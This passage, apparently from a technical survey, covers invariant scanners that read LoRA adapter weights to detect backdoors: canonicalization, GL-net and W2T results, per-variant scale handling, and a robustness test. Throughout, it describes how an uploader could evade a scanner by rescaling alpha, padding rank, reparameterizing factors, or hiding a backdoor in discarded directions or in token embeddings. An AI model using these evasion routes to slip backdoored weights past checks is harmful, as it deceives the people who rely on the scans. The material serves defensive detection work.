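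A scanner built on a discontinuous canonical form can still be stable. For example, its classifier might multiply the standard factors back together and use only the product, which changes smoothly. But Dym and colleagues prove that canonicalization keeps every continuous classifier continuous only if the canonicalization is continuous, so any discontinuous rule will make at least one continuous classifier jump. How strongly a particular trained network reacts near a jump has to be measured. Dym and colleagues found discontinuities in a trained canonicalization system for point clouds.

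### Ways around the jumps

One remedy is to average the classifier's output over several standard pairs, giving each pair a weight that falls to zero before its rule breaks down. Dym and colleagues call this a weighted frame. For example, the sign of the vector (0.71, −0.70) can be fixed by making either its first or its second entry positive. Weighting each rule by the size of its entry gives the classifier's outputs for (0.71, −0.70) and (−0.71, 0.70) weights of about 50.4% and 49.6%. For the nearby vector (0.70, −0.71), the weights are reversed, and the average changes only slightly. In contrast, a rule that makes the entry with the largest absolute value positive would flip the second vector but not the first.

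Full rotations need far more pairs. For O(d) acting on d×n matrices, Dym and colleagues construct a weighted frame with up to 2(d − 1)!·C(n, d − 1) members, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The stacked matrix of a balanced rank-16 pair for a 4096×4096 layer has d = 16 and n = 8192, so its frame could have up to about 10⁵⁹ members. Smaller frames may exist, but a scanner using this one would have to sample from it.

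Sampling worked in a small experiment on permutations by Dym and colleagues. They converted images of handwritten digits into sets of 100 points and trained a network to recognize the digits regardless of point order. Sorting the points by one coordinate, a discontinuous rule, gave 85.6% accuracy. Their two weighted frames reached 88.4% and 88.7% with 25 samples per test image, but only about 75% with one sample. Each extra sample requires another run of the classifier.

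Dym and colleagues attach the weights to transformations, whereas *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* attaches them to points on the orbit, as *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) points out. Weighting points suits GL(r) better in one respect, because the construction in *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* allows groups that, like GL(r), are not compact.

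Another remedy is to treat nearly equal singular values as a group. A small change to the update can rotate individual singular vectors in the group a long way, but the spaces they span are stable as long as a clear gap separates the group from the other singular values. A scanner can record these spaces with the projectors Σuₖuₖᵀ and Σvₖvₖᵀ, summed over the group. In the example with 1.001 and 0.999, both projectors are the identity for both updates. The two projectors don't record which input directions map to which output directions, but the group's part of the update, Σσₖuₖvₖᵀ, does. This method is still sensitive to the threshold for forming groups, because a small change can move a singular value across it.

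The matrices BBᵀ and AᵀA of the balanced pair require no thresholds. They are invariant and continuous everywhere, even where the balanced factors jump. For the two updates in the example, BBᵀ equals the update, so it changes by only 0.002. These matrices are large, with d_out² and d_in² entries, but a program can keep them in factored form and compute only the entries or projections it needs.

A scanner can also work without a standard pair. It can use the entries of BA, which vary continuously with B and A and have no sign or rotation ambiguity, or it can use a network that takes the thin factors directly, provided the network's layers respect the symmetry.

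## Classifiers with invariance built in

A network can read the thin factors directly and still give every pair on an orbit the same score if each of its layers respects the symmetry. Putterman and colleagues built the first such network for LoRA, GL-net, and compared it with four simpler models. Each model uses an adapter's weights to predict something about the fine-tuned model or its training data. None of the tasks is backdoor detection, so the results show which ways of reading an adapter preserve information but not how well a scanner would work.

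All five models end in an ordinary MLP and differ in the input they give it. The table gives rough operation counts for one 4096×4096 module at r = 16. A universal model can approximate any continuous invariant function of full-rank factors.

| Model | What the MLP reads | Invariant to | Universal | Preparation | One run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | all entries of B and A | nothing | yes | 0.13 million | 0.13 million |
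| Alignment | B and A, rotated towards a template | rotations | yes | 2.1 million | 0.13 million |
| Singular values | r numbers per module | every M | no | 2.1 million | at most 0.13 million |
| Dense product | all entries of BA | every M | yes | 268 million | 16.8 million |
| GL-net | a small product, such as 32×32 | every M | yes | 0.13 million | 0.13 million |

Putterman and colleagues also timed the models on rank-4 adapters for networks the size of the GPT-3 family, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The dense model ran out of memory on the largest. The others needed less than a second to prepare each adapter.

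### Linear layers that multiply from the outside

A layer is equivariant if reparameterizing its input by M reparameterizes its output by the same M. GL-net's linear layers multiply each factor on the side that M does not touch:

B → ΦB and A → AΨᵀ

Each module has its own learned matrices Φ and Ψ, with k rows each. The layer is equivariant because Φ(BM) = (ΦB)M and (M⁻¹A)Ψᵀ = M⁻¹(AΨᵀ).

Putterman and colleagues prove that no other linear layer is equivariant. Their proof uses Schur's lemma, a result from representation theory, but a few particular choices of M are enough to rule out the alternatives:

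1. One module's output cannot depend on another module's factors. If M = 2I in module 1 and M = I in module 2, any contribution from module 1 to module 2's output would double or halve, but that output must stay the same.
2. The new B cannot depend on A. With M = 2I, a contribution from A would halve, but the new B must double.
3. Each row of the new B is therefore a sum of rows of the old B, each multiplied by some r×r matrix L. Equivariance requires LM = ML for every M. A diagonal M with distinct entries forces L to be diagonal, and permutations then force its diagonal entries to be equal. So L only multiplies a row by a number, and the whole layer is multiplication by some Φ on the left. The same argument gives Ψ for A.

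These layers cannot even add a constant to their output, as ordinary layers do, because a constant matrix C would have to satisfy CM = C for every M, and only C = 0 does.

### A nonlinearity that scales whole rows

Ordinary networks put a simple nonlinear function between linear layers, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero. ReLU breaks the symmetry. In the 2×2 example, the original factors, diag(2, 1) and the identity, have no negative entries, so their product after ReLU is still diag(2, 1). Transforming the factors by the M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) puts a −1 in the new A. ReLU replaces it with 0, and the product becomes the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (0, 1).

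GL-net instead multiplies each row of B by a number that depends only on BA:

- row i of B is multiplied by f(sum of row i of BA)
- column j of A is multiplied by f(sum of column j of BA)

Any function f works. Putterman and colleagues often use one that equals 1 for positive sums and 0 otherwise, which switches entire rows and columns on or off. A program can find the row sums without forming BA by adding up the columns of A and multiplying B by the result. In the example, this gives (2, 1) for both versions of the factors.

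This on/off function jumps when a sum crosses zero, so a tiny change to the update could change the score abruptly. This may seldom happen in practice, because the researchers tuned the number of linear layers and often found that one was enough, so they left the nonlinearity out in those cases.

### The head that makes the output invariant

GL-net's last step before the MLP is to multiply the reduced factors together, which cancels M:

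(ΦB)(AΨᵀ) = Φ(BA)Ψᵀ

Suppose Φ is the row (1, 1) and Ψ is the row (1, 2). In the 2×2 example, ΦB = (2, 1) and AΨᵀ is the column (1, 2), so their product is 2·1 + 1·2 = 4. Applying M changes these to (2, 3) and (−1, 2), but the product is still −2 + 6 = 4. Negating B would give −4, so GL-net can distinguish ΔW from −ΔW, even though the two have the same singular values.

With about 32 rows in Φ and in Ψ, each module yields a 32×32 product. The MLP takes the products of all modules as input, and it is the only part of GL-net that combines information from different modules.

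With a single linear layer, GL-net is a dense-product model whose first layer is restricted to computing 1,024 weighted sums of the entries of BA. For a 4096×4096 module, Φ and Ψ contain 262,144 learned weights, while an MLP that takes every entry of BA as input would need 537 million in its first layer with only 32 hidden units. A few thousand adapters is a small training set for either number of weights, but far smaller relative to the MLP's.

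A GL-net's output depends only on the product BA, even when the factors are rank-deficient. Padding the factors therefore doesn't change the output, so one trained GL-net can accept adapters of any rank.

The approach also extends to some variants of LoRA. DoRA stores a vector of column magnitudes alongside B and A. M does not change this vector, so Putterman and colleagues suggest giving it to the MLP as an extra input. KronA combines two matrices by a Kronecker product instead of an ordinary one, so the only remaining symmetry is multiplying one matrix by a number and dividing the other by it.

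### What universality guarantees

By the universality theorem, networks of the given type can uniformly approximate any continuous invariant function, to any tolerance, on any compact set of full-rank factors. Networks that use only the singular values of ΔW cannot, because ΔW and −ΔW have the same singular values and many invariant functions distinguish them.

For a scanner, the guarantee is much weaker for the raw-factor model than for GL-net. Because K is bounded and an orbit is not, an uploader can choose an M that moves the factors outside K, where the theorem doesn't cover the raw-factor model. If an invariant model scores one pair correctly, it also scores the rest of that pair's orbit correctly.

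The published proof for the alignment model has a gap because it treats alignment as continuous, but alignment is discontinuous where the matrix that determines the rotation is singular. The theorem still holds because the set of all rotated copies of pairs in K is also compact, and an MLP that approximates the function on this larger set does so on every aligned pair.

For GL-net, the proof sets Φ and Ψ to the identity, so the head multiplies the full factors and GL-net becomes the dense model. The guarantee therefore does not cover the version in which Φ and Ψ discard some directions. That version classifies an update from 1,024 numbers, which can be the same for different rank-16 updates. Training determines which directions are kept, so a new type of backdoor could lie mostly in the discarded ones, and an attacker who knew both matrices could design a backdoor that does.

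### The experiments

Putterman and colleagues trained three collections of adapters:

- 3,900 rank-4 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, each trained on 21 photographs of one celebrity, with randomly chosen training settings.
- 2,046 rank-32 adapters for the same generator, two for every nonempty subset of the ten classes in Imagenette, a collection of labelled photographs. The training data contained one image per class, and the settings were fixed.
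- 2,000 rank-4 adapters for the language model Qwen2-1.5B, on the key and value projections. The training data were school science questions from the ARC benchmark, with a random selection of 19 sources left out. The learning rate varied by a factor of up to 100.

The results on held-out adapters were:

| Prediction | Raw factors | Alignment | Singular values | Dense product | GL-net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
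| CLIP score (R²) | 0.333 | 0.856 | 0.863 | 0.871 | 0.884 |
| Celebrity's attributes | 72.4% | 87.2% | 77.3% | 89.1% | 91.3% |
| Imagenette classes present | 49.6% | 87.8% | 65.6% | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| Number of classes | 20.9% | 35.2% | 73.1% | 31.6% | 46.8% |
| Data sources present | 51.6% | 55.0% | 55.1% | 62.5% | 60.5% |
| Validation loss (R²) | 0.113 | 0.821 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge (R²) | 0.107 | 0.965 | 0.983 | 0.981 | 0.987 |

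GL-net best predicted the CLIP score, which measures how well a generator's images match their prompts. For this task, its head used only one number per module. The raw-factor model's mean squared error on new adapters was 0.988, compared with 0.111 for GL-net. Always guessing the average should give about 1, so the raw-factor model did even worse than its reported R² of 0.333 suggests. That R² is probably a squared correlation, which doesn't penalize predictions of the wrong size. The raw-factor model's error on the training adapters was only 0.047, so it had mostly memorized them.

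Raw factors also performed at chance (about 50%) on the Imagenette classes, each of which is present in about half of the adapters. Singular values did moderately better, at 65.6%. The classes differ in what the images show, and much of that information is apparently in the directions of the update.

The ranking reversed when the models predicted the number of classes, which equals the number of training images. The singular-value model was right 73.1% of the time and GL-net 46.8%, while always guessing five would be right 24.6% of the time. Putterman and colleagues calculated how often a model would be right if it recognized each class separately and then counted. With GL-net's 90.4% accuracy per class, errors would cancel often enough to give the right count 46.1% of the time, very close to its actual score. With the singular-value model's 65.6% per class, the same strategy would be right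 only 21% of the time, so that model must have used something else, probably the overall size of the update, which Salama and colleagues had earlier linked to the size of the training set.

Singular values are a function of BA, so the universal dense model could in principle have learned to use them, but it scored 31.6%. A theorem about what a network can represent is therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from 2,000 examples. A scanner may do better if it receives both singular values and GL-net's features.

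Validation loss and ARC accuracy were easy to predict from singular values alone. The training settings varied widely, so the size of the update probably indicated how far training had progressed. A backdoor scanner cannot rely on backdoored and benign adapters differing in update size, and if the adapters used to test it do differ this way, its accuracy will be misleading.

Predicting the data sources is the task closest to backdoor detection, because both involve determining whether particular examples were in the training data. The best model reached 62.5%, and even this may overstate how well it recognized individual sources. A model given only the number of missing sources, and giving the same answer for all 19, would be right about 75% of the time. But backdoors could be considerably easier to detect, because poisoned examples teach a distinctive response, while one more source of science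 questions teaches little new.

In a separate test, the researchers trained the models on rank-4 celebrity adapters and tested them on ranks from 1 to 32. The dense model and GL-net mostly kept their accuracy, except at rank 1. The singular-value model did not transfer well, although the researchers padded short lists of singular values with zeros and cut long ones to four values.

### Why alignment did well

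The alignment model is invariant only to rotations, yet it came within about two percentage points of the dense model on both the celebrity attributes and the Imagenette classes. This fits the earlier argument that factors trained with a common recipe vary within an orbit mostly by rotation. Every adapter in a collection had the same rank, and presumably the same scale of initialization. The learning rate varied by a factor of 30 across the celebrity adapters, but under gradient flow the learning rate does not affect the balance between B and A.

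Different seeds also give different updates, because the first changes in training have the form XA₀ (*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, 2026). No choice of M can remove these differences, which make the task harder for all five models.

These results apply to unaltered files. Alignment does not undo rescaling, and Putterman and colleagues did not test balancing the factors first as a remedy.

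### Training on random reparameterizations

A developer who has a scanner for raw factors can keep its architecture and change the training data. Each time training uses an adapter, the program applies a fresh random M to every module and keeps the label. This is data augmentation, which is also used to train image classifiers to ignore small shifts and rotations. Applying M adds about 2.1 million operations for a 4096×4096 module at rank 16.

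Ordinary training sets contain a little of this variation, because each random seed effectively supplies one rotation. The raw-factor model's results suggest that one rotation per adapter is not enough, at least with a few thousand adapters. Putterman and colleagues did not test a model trained on many random copies, so how much augmentation would help is unknown.

Choosing M = −I reverses the sign of every entry of B and A, and therefore of any weighted sum of those entries, so the only invariant weighted sum is zero. The simplest useful invariants are the entries of BA, which are sums of products. An augmented network has to learn from examples which entries of B to multiply by which entries of A, whereas GL-net performs this multiplication by design.

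Augmentation also gives only approximate invariance, and only over the range of M that the program samples. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) shows this with handwritten digits. A 6 rotated too far looks like a 9, so the paper's method learns to sample rotations of up to 45 degrees, and the classifier becomes approximately invariant within that range. The paper contrasts this with complete invariance, where the set of sampled transformations is closed under composition. The set of rotations up to 45 degrees is not closed, because two rotations of 30 degrees make one of 60.

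For LoRA, a program can sample uniformly from the rotations in O(r), but not from all of GL(r), which is unbounded and has no uniform probability distribution. If the training copies use scales from 0.1 to 10, an uploader can pick a scale outside that range, such as 1,000. A scanner could avoid this problem by balancing the factors first, which leaves only rotations to sample. This would also avoid the unstable sign rules of a canonical form.

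Small errors still matter within the sampled range. For an adapter with 64 modules at rank 16, an attacker can vary 16,384 numbers without changing the model, and can search for a combination that the scanner misjudges. An exactly invariant scanner gives all these combinations the same score, apart from rounding.

### Later networks that read adapters

*GL Equivariant Metanetworks for Learning on Low Rank Weight Spaces* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the GL-net work, expands the datasets to more than ten thousand adapters. It reports that models trained on adapters for one base model can work on adapters for others in the same family, and that these models estimate CLIP scores and ARC accuracy more than 50,000 times faster than standard evaluation.

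Han and colleagues, whose network W2T reads canonical components, compare the two approaches directly. W2T projects the input and output directions of each singular component separately, then uses the singular value to scale and shift the result, which becomes a token. One Transformer processes the tokens of a module, and another processes the modules, which are labeled by layer and type. Modules can therefore interact earlier than in GL-net. The AUROC in the table measures how well each network separates adapters with a given attribute from those without it.

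| Prediction | Best raw-factor network | GL-net | W2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity's attributes (AUROC) | 0.607 | 0.895 | 0.896 |
| Bird traits (AUROC) | 0.504 | 0.698 | 0.737 |
| Emotions in training text (AUROC) | 0.518 | 0.478 | 0.613 |
| Accuracy on ARC-Easy (correlation) | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.990 |

On the celebrity adapters, GL-net and W2T are nearly tied and far ahead of the raw-factor networks, so respecting the symmetry mattered much more there than how the network did it. W2T leads on the other tasks, although a reimplemented baseline may be less well tuned than it would be by its own designers. None of the networks predicted emotions well. In the last row, the best raw-factor network nearly matched GL-net, which shows that raw factors can be informative, but its rank correlation was at most 0.75, compared with 0.94 for GL-net.

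Han and colleagues also trained the networks to predict ARC-Easy accuracy and then, without further training, used them to search for adapters trained on the same task as a given one. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, W2T averaged 65.7, GL-net 44.0, and a simple comparison of raw weights 35.7. W2T's average is high in large part because it scored 99.1 on ARC-Challenge, which is closely related to its training task. For adapters trained on school mathematics, W2T scored 25.0, below the 33.4 from comparing raw weights.

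Both W2T and GL-net transferred from adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to adapters for version 1.5 with almost no loss, while the raw-factor networks stayed near chance. These two base models are close relatives, so the result is weak evidence about transfer between models like Llama and Qwen. Han and colleagues note that W2T does not yet handle merged adapters.

Duszenko and Bielak trained 100,000 Stable Diffusion adapters on 264 kinds of image and found that the weights contain information about the training concepts. For language models, *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) cites an earlier finding that adapters group poorly by subject when compared by their flattened weights, but well when compared by the shifts they cause in the model's activations. Measuring those shifts requires running the model. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*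 (2026) analyses adapters through the SVD of BA, computed by QR, instead of using the raw factors. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) places the LoRA symmetry in a wider family that includes attention heads, where pairs of matrices also affect the output only through their product.

The same ambiguity affects networks that generate adapters. A network that learns to predict the average of equivalent factors can lose the update, just as a merging tool can. *Prompt2Effect* (2026), which generates adapters for video models, trained faster and more steadily with SVD-based canonical factors as targets than with raw factors, and its final error was much lower. *Adapters as Data* (2026) compresses adapters into a shared space and can generate new ones from it. It works mainly with rank-1 adapters, where the only freedom in each module is one common scale, and adds rank-2 adapters by padding.

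LoRAcle, a group of models on Hugging Face, describes an adapter's behaviour in words. According to the model card *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, it converts the adapter's SVD directions into tokens and feeds them to the frozen base model, without running the fine-tuned model. The version described in *LoRAcle* uses 16 directions for each of 7 modules in each of 48 layers, for a total of 5,376 tokens.

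An early version failed completely, which its successor's card, *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, attributes to the size of the tokens. Their size varied 32-fold, as does the scale α/r between ranks 1 and 32. The developers switched to α/√r, which varies less than 6-fold, and trained on 25,000 synthetic adapters. The model then began to predict descriptions better from the right adapter's tokens than from another adapter's. The Olmo version had a similar problem until its developers doubled the strength of the tokens. Removing M from the input does not put adapters on a common scale, and differences in scale alone can make a network fail.

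## From an adapter file to an invariant score

A scanner with invariant features can still fail if it computes them from the wrong matrix. The weights file contains neither the scale nor the update, and variants of LoRA combine the stored matrices in different ways. Before measuring anything, a scanner has to work out what the file does to the base model:

1. Read the weights and the configuration, and match each pair of factors to its module.
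2. Compute the scale s of each module.
3. Identify the method from the configuration and from any extra matrices or vectors in the file.
4. Convert the factors to 64-bit numbers, compute the core matrix by QR, and multiply it by s.
5. Compute the singular values and drop those that are zero apart from rounding.
6. Compute the features and the score.

### Finding the right scale

The scale s is α/r for ordinary LoRA and α/√r for the rsLoRA variant. Hugging Face's LoRA documentation gives 8 as the default for both r and α, so if a configuration file omits both, s = 1 for ordinary LoRA. Developers can also set the rank and α of individual modules in two lists, rank_pattern and alpha_pattern, using either full names or patterns. An entry for "foo" covers every layer with that name, while "^foo" covers only the one at the top level of the model. A scanner has to follow the library's matching rules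 exactly, or it will give some modules the wrong scale.

People who convert adapters between formats can lose the correct scale. Hugging Face advises them to leave out any setting they don't understand, and gives `use_rslora` as an example. Leaving out this flag is harmless for ordinary LoRA, but if the developer trained the adapter with rsLoRA at r = 16, it makes the update four times smaller. The scanner should still use the scale in the converted file, because the user's software will apply it.

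The r in the formula is the nominal rank, so the scanner must compute s before it drops any components. Suppose an uploader pads a rank-16 adapter to rank 64 and raises α from 16 to 64 to keep s at 1. A scanner that first removed the 48 empty components and then computed s as 64/16 would overestimate the update by a factor of four.

### Why a scanner cannot ignore α

If a scanner measures BA and leaves out s, an uploader can change the scanner's measurements without changing the model. Multiplying α by c and dividing B by c leaves sBA the same but divides BA by c. No M changes BA, so a scanner can be exactly invariant to GL(r) and still depend on an arbitrary scale.

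The rank-1 adapter from the first worked example has an update with a norm of 25, and the logistic regression there gave it a score of 0.73. If the uploader raises α from 1 to 100 and divides B by 100, the norm of BA falls to 0.25 and the score to 0.02.

This changes only the measures of size. Dividing all the measurements by the adapter's total size would not fix this, because alpha_pattern gives each module its own α. An adapter with 64 modules then has 64 free scales, and the uploader can make any module look large or small relative to the others. Dividing each module's measurements by that module's own norm would work, but it would discard all information about size, while reading the configuration file is easier and loses no information.

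### Dropping empty components

Padding adds singular values that would be exactly zero without rounding, and a scanner needs a threshold to remove them. The earlier bound on rounding error, roughly 2u·‖B‖·‖A‖ for well-conditioned factors, is an unsafe threshold because ‖B‖·‖A‖ is not invariant, so an uploader can raise it at will. In the 2×2 example, the M with rows (1, 4096) and (0, 1) gives the factors norms of about 8192 and 4096. With u for 32-bit numbers, the threshold is about 4. Both of the adapter's true singular values, 2 and 1, fall below it, so the scanner would remove them and report that the adapter does nothing.

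The product of the balanced factors' norms is the sum of the singular values, which depends only on the update, so the threshold 2u(σ₁ + … + σᵣ) is safe. For the same file, this threshold is about 0.0000004.

Any fixed threshold creates a jump when a singular value crosses it. Features that barely respond to small singular values, such as the Frobenius norm, don't need a threshold and so avoid the jump.

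### Parts of an adapter outside the factors

An adapter file can contain trained weights besides the B and A matrices. According to Hugging Face's LoRA documentation, developers can train and save the embeddings of selected tokens (the vectors that represent those tokens at the model's input) or whole modules, such as a classifier at the end of the network. They can also train the base model's bias vectors or add a bias after B.

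M does not affect any of these weights, so a scanner can use them directly as invariant features. It should not skip them, because an attacker could put part of a backdoor in the trigger token's embedding, and a score computed only from sBA would miss that part.

Some configuration settings change the model even when all the weights are the same. Activated LoRA (aLoRA) applies the adapter only from the last occurrence of a token sequence specified in the configuration file. Two aLoRA files with identical updates can therefore behave differently on the same prompt. Another setting, layer_replication, repeats layers of the base model and gives each copy its own factors. A scanner that does not support such a setting should report that it cannot score the file, because a user could mistake a low score for a pass.

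### How the symmetry differs between variants

Many LoRA variants store different matrices or combine them differently. For each variant, the table gives the matrix that a scanner should measure and the changes to the stored matrices that always leave the model the same.

| Method | Stored in each module | Changes that leave the model the same | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rsLoRA, LoRA+, QLoRA | B, A | every M | sBA |
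| PiSSA | B, A | every M | sBA minus its starting value |
| DoRA | B, A, magnitudes m | every M, with m fixed | the whole new matrix minus W₀ |
| AdaLoRA, exactly orthogonal | P, Λ, Q | signs and order | sPΛQ |
| AdaLoRA, any file | P, Λ, Q | every M, and two scales per component | sPΛQ |
| KronA | two small matrices | one common scale | their Kronecker product |

LoRA+ changes only the learning rates, so its files have the same form and symmetry as ordinary LoRA files, as Putterman and colleagues note. QLoRA trains ordinary factors on a quantized base model, which stores each weight in fewer bits. M cancels as before, but a scanner that compares the update with W₀ should use the quantized W₀.

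The starting values of B and A can also matter. Hugging Face describes an initialization called LoftQ, which chooses them to correct quantization errors. The update in a LoftQ adapter file therefore includes a correction unrelated to the training data. A scanner trained on adapters that started at zero might treat that correction as learned behaviour.

Convolutional layers are common in image generators, and their adapters consist of two convolutions in a row, with r channels in between. Putterman and colleagues only need to flatten every dimension except those channels to turn the two convolutions into an ordinary B and A.

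### PiSSA and the altered base matrix

PiSSA starts training from the r largest singular components of W₀. It removes them from the base matrix and puts them in the factors. Leaving out s, W₀ = W_res + B₀A₀, where W_res is what remains of the base matrix. After training, the layer uses W_res + BA, so its change from the original model is

W_res + BA − W₀ = BA − B₀A₀

BA alone is a misleading measure of how much training changed the model. Suppose W₀ = diag(5, 1) and r = 1. The factors then start at B₀A₀ = diag(5, 0), and W_res is diag(0, 1). If training moves BA to diag(5.1, 0), its singular value is 5.1, but the model has changed by only 0.1. A scanner that treated BA as an ordinary update would mostly measure the base model.

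Hugging Face provides a function that converts a PiSSA adapter to an ordinary one by subtracting the starting product. The same can be done with thin matrices:

BA − B₀A₀ = [B −B₀][A; A₀]

The new factors have an inner dimension of 2r, so the core matrix is 2r×2r. Any M applied to B and A still cancels.

The conversion requires B₀A₀. A scanner can recompute it from W₀, but the result will be slightly off if the developer used the library's fast approximate SVD. In the example, an error of 1% in B₀A₀ is 0.05, half the size of the real change. Getting the starting factors or the altered base matrix from the developer is better. OLoRA, CorDA and LoRA-GA have the same problem because they also alter the base matrix before training.

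### DoRA and the magnitude vector

DoRA separates the length of each row of the weight matrix from its direction. Hugging Face's *Weight-Decomposed Low-Rank Adaptation (DoRA)* explains that ordinary LoRA handles the direction and a separate trained parameter handles the magnitude. With m as the vector of magnitudes, the new matrix is

W′ = diag(g)(W₀ + sBA), where gᵢ = mᵢ / ‖row i of W₀ + sBA‖

M cancels in BA, so W′ stays the same. Putterman and colleagues' formula uses the length of each column instead of each row. Zelenin and Zhuravlyova (2026), in *Scaling DoRA*, report that the PEFT and torchtune libraries use rows, and PyTorch's code for merging DoRA adapters does too. The number of entries in m shows which convention a file follows, unless the matrix is square.

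BA alone can also be misleading for DoRA. Suppose W₀ = diag(5, 1) and sBA = diag(2, 1), which sum to diag(7, 2). DoRA initializes m to the row lengths of W₀, which are 5 and 1. If training doesn't change m, DoRA rescales the rows of the sum to those lengths, and W′ = W₀. The adapter then has no effect, even though the singular values of sBA are 2 and 1. Conversely, if BA is zero and m is (10, 1), the adapter doubles the layer's first output.

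The example also shows that in DoRA, unlike in ordinary LoRA, different products BA can give the same model, because DoRA removes any positive rescaling of a row of W₀ + sBA. An uploader can multiply row i by 1 + t by adding t times that row to the update. This raises the rank of the update by at most one, so an uploader who pads the file by k components can rescale k rows freely. A feature that depends only on BA and m is invariant to M, but it can therefore still give different scores to two files for the same DoRA model.

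The safe matrix to measure is the effective change, W′ − W₀. It can be written as

(diag(g) − I)W₀ + diag(g)sBA

The first term usually has a much higher rank than r, so a scanner cannot get the singular values of the whole change from an r×r core matrix. It can instead form W′ one module at a time and compute them directly, but this takes much more computation than LoRA requires.

The norm is cheaper. Let wᵢ be row i of W₀, and let cᵢ be its dot product with row i of sBA. The squared length of row i of the effective change is then

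mᵢ² + ‖wᵢ‖² − 2gᵢ(‖wᵢ‖² + cᵢ)

For the first row of the example, this is 25 + 25 − 2(5/7)(25 + 10) = 0, as it should be. Finding gᵢ requires the length of row i of W₀ + sBA. Zelenin and Zhuravlyova compute its square as ‖wᵢ‖² + 2cᵢ + ‖row i of sBA‖², using only the thin matrix W₀Aᵀ and the r×r matrix AAᵀ. For an 8192×8192 layer at r = 512, the two matrices take 17MB in 32-bit numbers, compared with 256MB for BA. Computing AAᵀ loses accuracy when A is badly conditioned, so a scanner should balance the factors first.

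Precision matters even for untouched files, because g is usually very close to 1. Zelenin and Zhuravlyova examined 1.77 million values of g in an adapter for the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B. All of them would round to 1 in bfloat16, so a scanner that computed g in that format would miss the rescaling. A fifth would round to 1 even in float16.

### AdaLoRA and other three-part forms

*AdaLoRA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives more rank to the modules that need it most. It writes the update as PΛQ to imitate an SVD, where P is d_out×r, Λ is diagonal, and Q is r×d_in. During training, it scores each component's importance and sets the entries of Λ for the least important ones to zero. It keeps their columns of P and rows of Q so that a component dropped by mistake can recover.

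If P has orthonormal columns, Q has orthonormal rows, and the diagonal entries of Λ are nonzero and differ in absolute value, then PΛQ is an SVD apart from signs and order. The only ways to get another factorization of this form with the same update are to reorder the components and to flip the signs of any two of a component's three factors (its column of P, entry of Λ, and row of Q).

But AdaLoRA only encourages orthogonality. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

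‖PᵀP − I‖² + ‖QQᵀ − I‖²

This penalizes large departures during training but does not rule them out, and it has no effect on a file that someone edits afterwards. Any LoRA pair takes this form with P = B, Λ = I and Q = A. In the 2×2 example, this gives P = diag(2, 1), with Λ and Q both the identity. A scanner that took the entries of Λ for singular values would read 1 and 1 instead of 2 and 1.

Without orthogonality, each component has two free scales. Multiplying its column of P by a and its row of Q by b leaves PΛQ unchanged if its entry of Λ is divided by ab. Together with mixing, these scales make r² + r numbers redundant, or 272 at r = 16. Where Λ has a zero, the uploader can also fill the matching column of P and row of Q with any values.

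The remedy is to ignore the names of the three parts. Pitzalis and colleagues absorb the diagonal into one factor, for example as B = PΛ and A = Q, and then compute singular values as for LoRA. Pruning changes the number of active components, so to get the scale right, a scanner should check whether the software divides α by the original rank or by the number of components that remain.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* reports that SteLLA makes the outer matrices strictly orthogonal and PoLAR makes them approximately so, while both allow any r×r matrix in the middle. With strict orthogonality, an uploader can rotate the two outer matrices independently and adjust the middle one to match. This gives 240 degrees of freedom at r = 16, whereas an exact SVD leaves only the signs and order free. SoRA drops the orthogonality constraint. A scanner can handle all three methods by multiplying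 the middle factor into B.

### KronA

KronA's update is the Kronecker product of two small matrices, X and Y. This product replaces each entry of X with that entry times Y. For example, diag(2, 1) and the 2×2 identity give diag(2, 2, 1, 1). Two 64×64 matrices can produce a 4096×4096 update of full rank.

The only freedom is to multiply X by a scalar and divide Y by the same scalar, so ‖X‖·‖Y‖ is invariant. In ordinary LoRA, ‖B‖·‖A‖ is not invariant, so a scanner's list of invariant features for one method cannot be reused for another.

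The singular values of the update are the products of each singular value of X with each singular value of Y, so a scanner can compute them without forming the full update matrix. For a network such as GL-net, Putterman and colleagues suggest flattening X and Y into two vectors and treating them as a rank-1 LoRA pair.

### Testing a scanner for dependence on the factors

Reading a scanner's formulas may be enough to establish whether it is invariant. But its code may differ from the formulas, and a test can catch mistakes in any of the steps above. The following test needs only a set of adapters and the finished scanner:

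1. Score every adapter as stored.
2. For each module, draw M = Q₁DQ₂, where Q₁ and Q₂ are random rotations. The largest entry of the diagonal matrix D is √κ, the smallest is 1/√κ, and the others are random between these on a logarithmic scale. This gives M a condition number of exactly κ.
3. Score the adapter again with the new factors. Repeat with at least 20 draws for each κ, for example 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Also test common scales, for example from 0.01 to 100.
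4. Replace the factors with those computed by an SVD of BA, both in balanced form and with all the singular values in B.
5. Pad the factors with zero columns in B and random rows in A, correct the scale, and mix the result with an M of the larger size.
6. Multiply α by a constant and divide B by it.
7. Report the largest change in score and the share of adapters whose label changes, separately for each kind of transformation.

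The Q factor in the QR factorization of a matrix with independent Gaussian entries is a random rotation, provided that R has a positive diagonal. For an adapter with 64 modules of 4096×4096 at rank 16, one draw takes about 134 million operations, so the scanner itself probably accounts for most of the running time.

The separate reports matter because different transformations reveal different mistakes. The table shows the test results for three toy scanners on the 2×2 example, with r = 2 and α = 2. Each scanner flags an adapter if its measurement exceeds 2.5.

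| Transformation | ‖B‖ | ‖BA‖ | ‖sBA‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Common scale of 10 | 22.4 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 3.00 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Balanced SVD | 1.73 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Padding to rank 4, with B doubled to keep the update | 4.47 | 4.47 | 2.24 |
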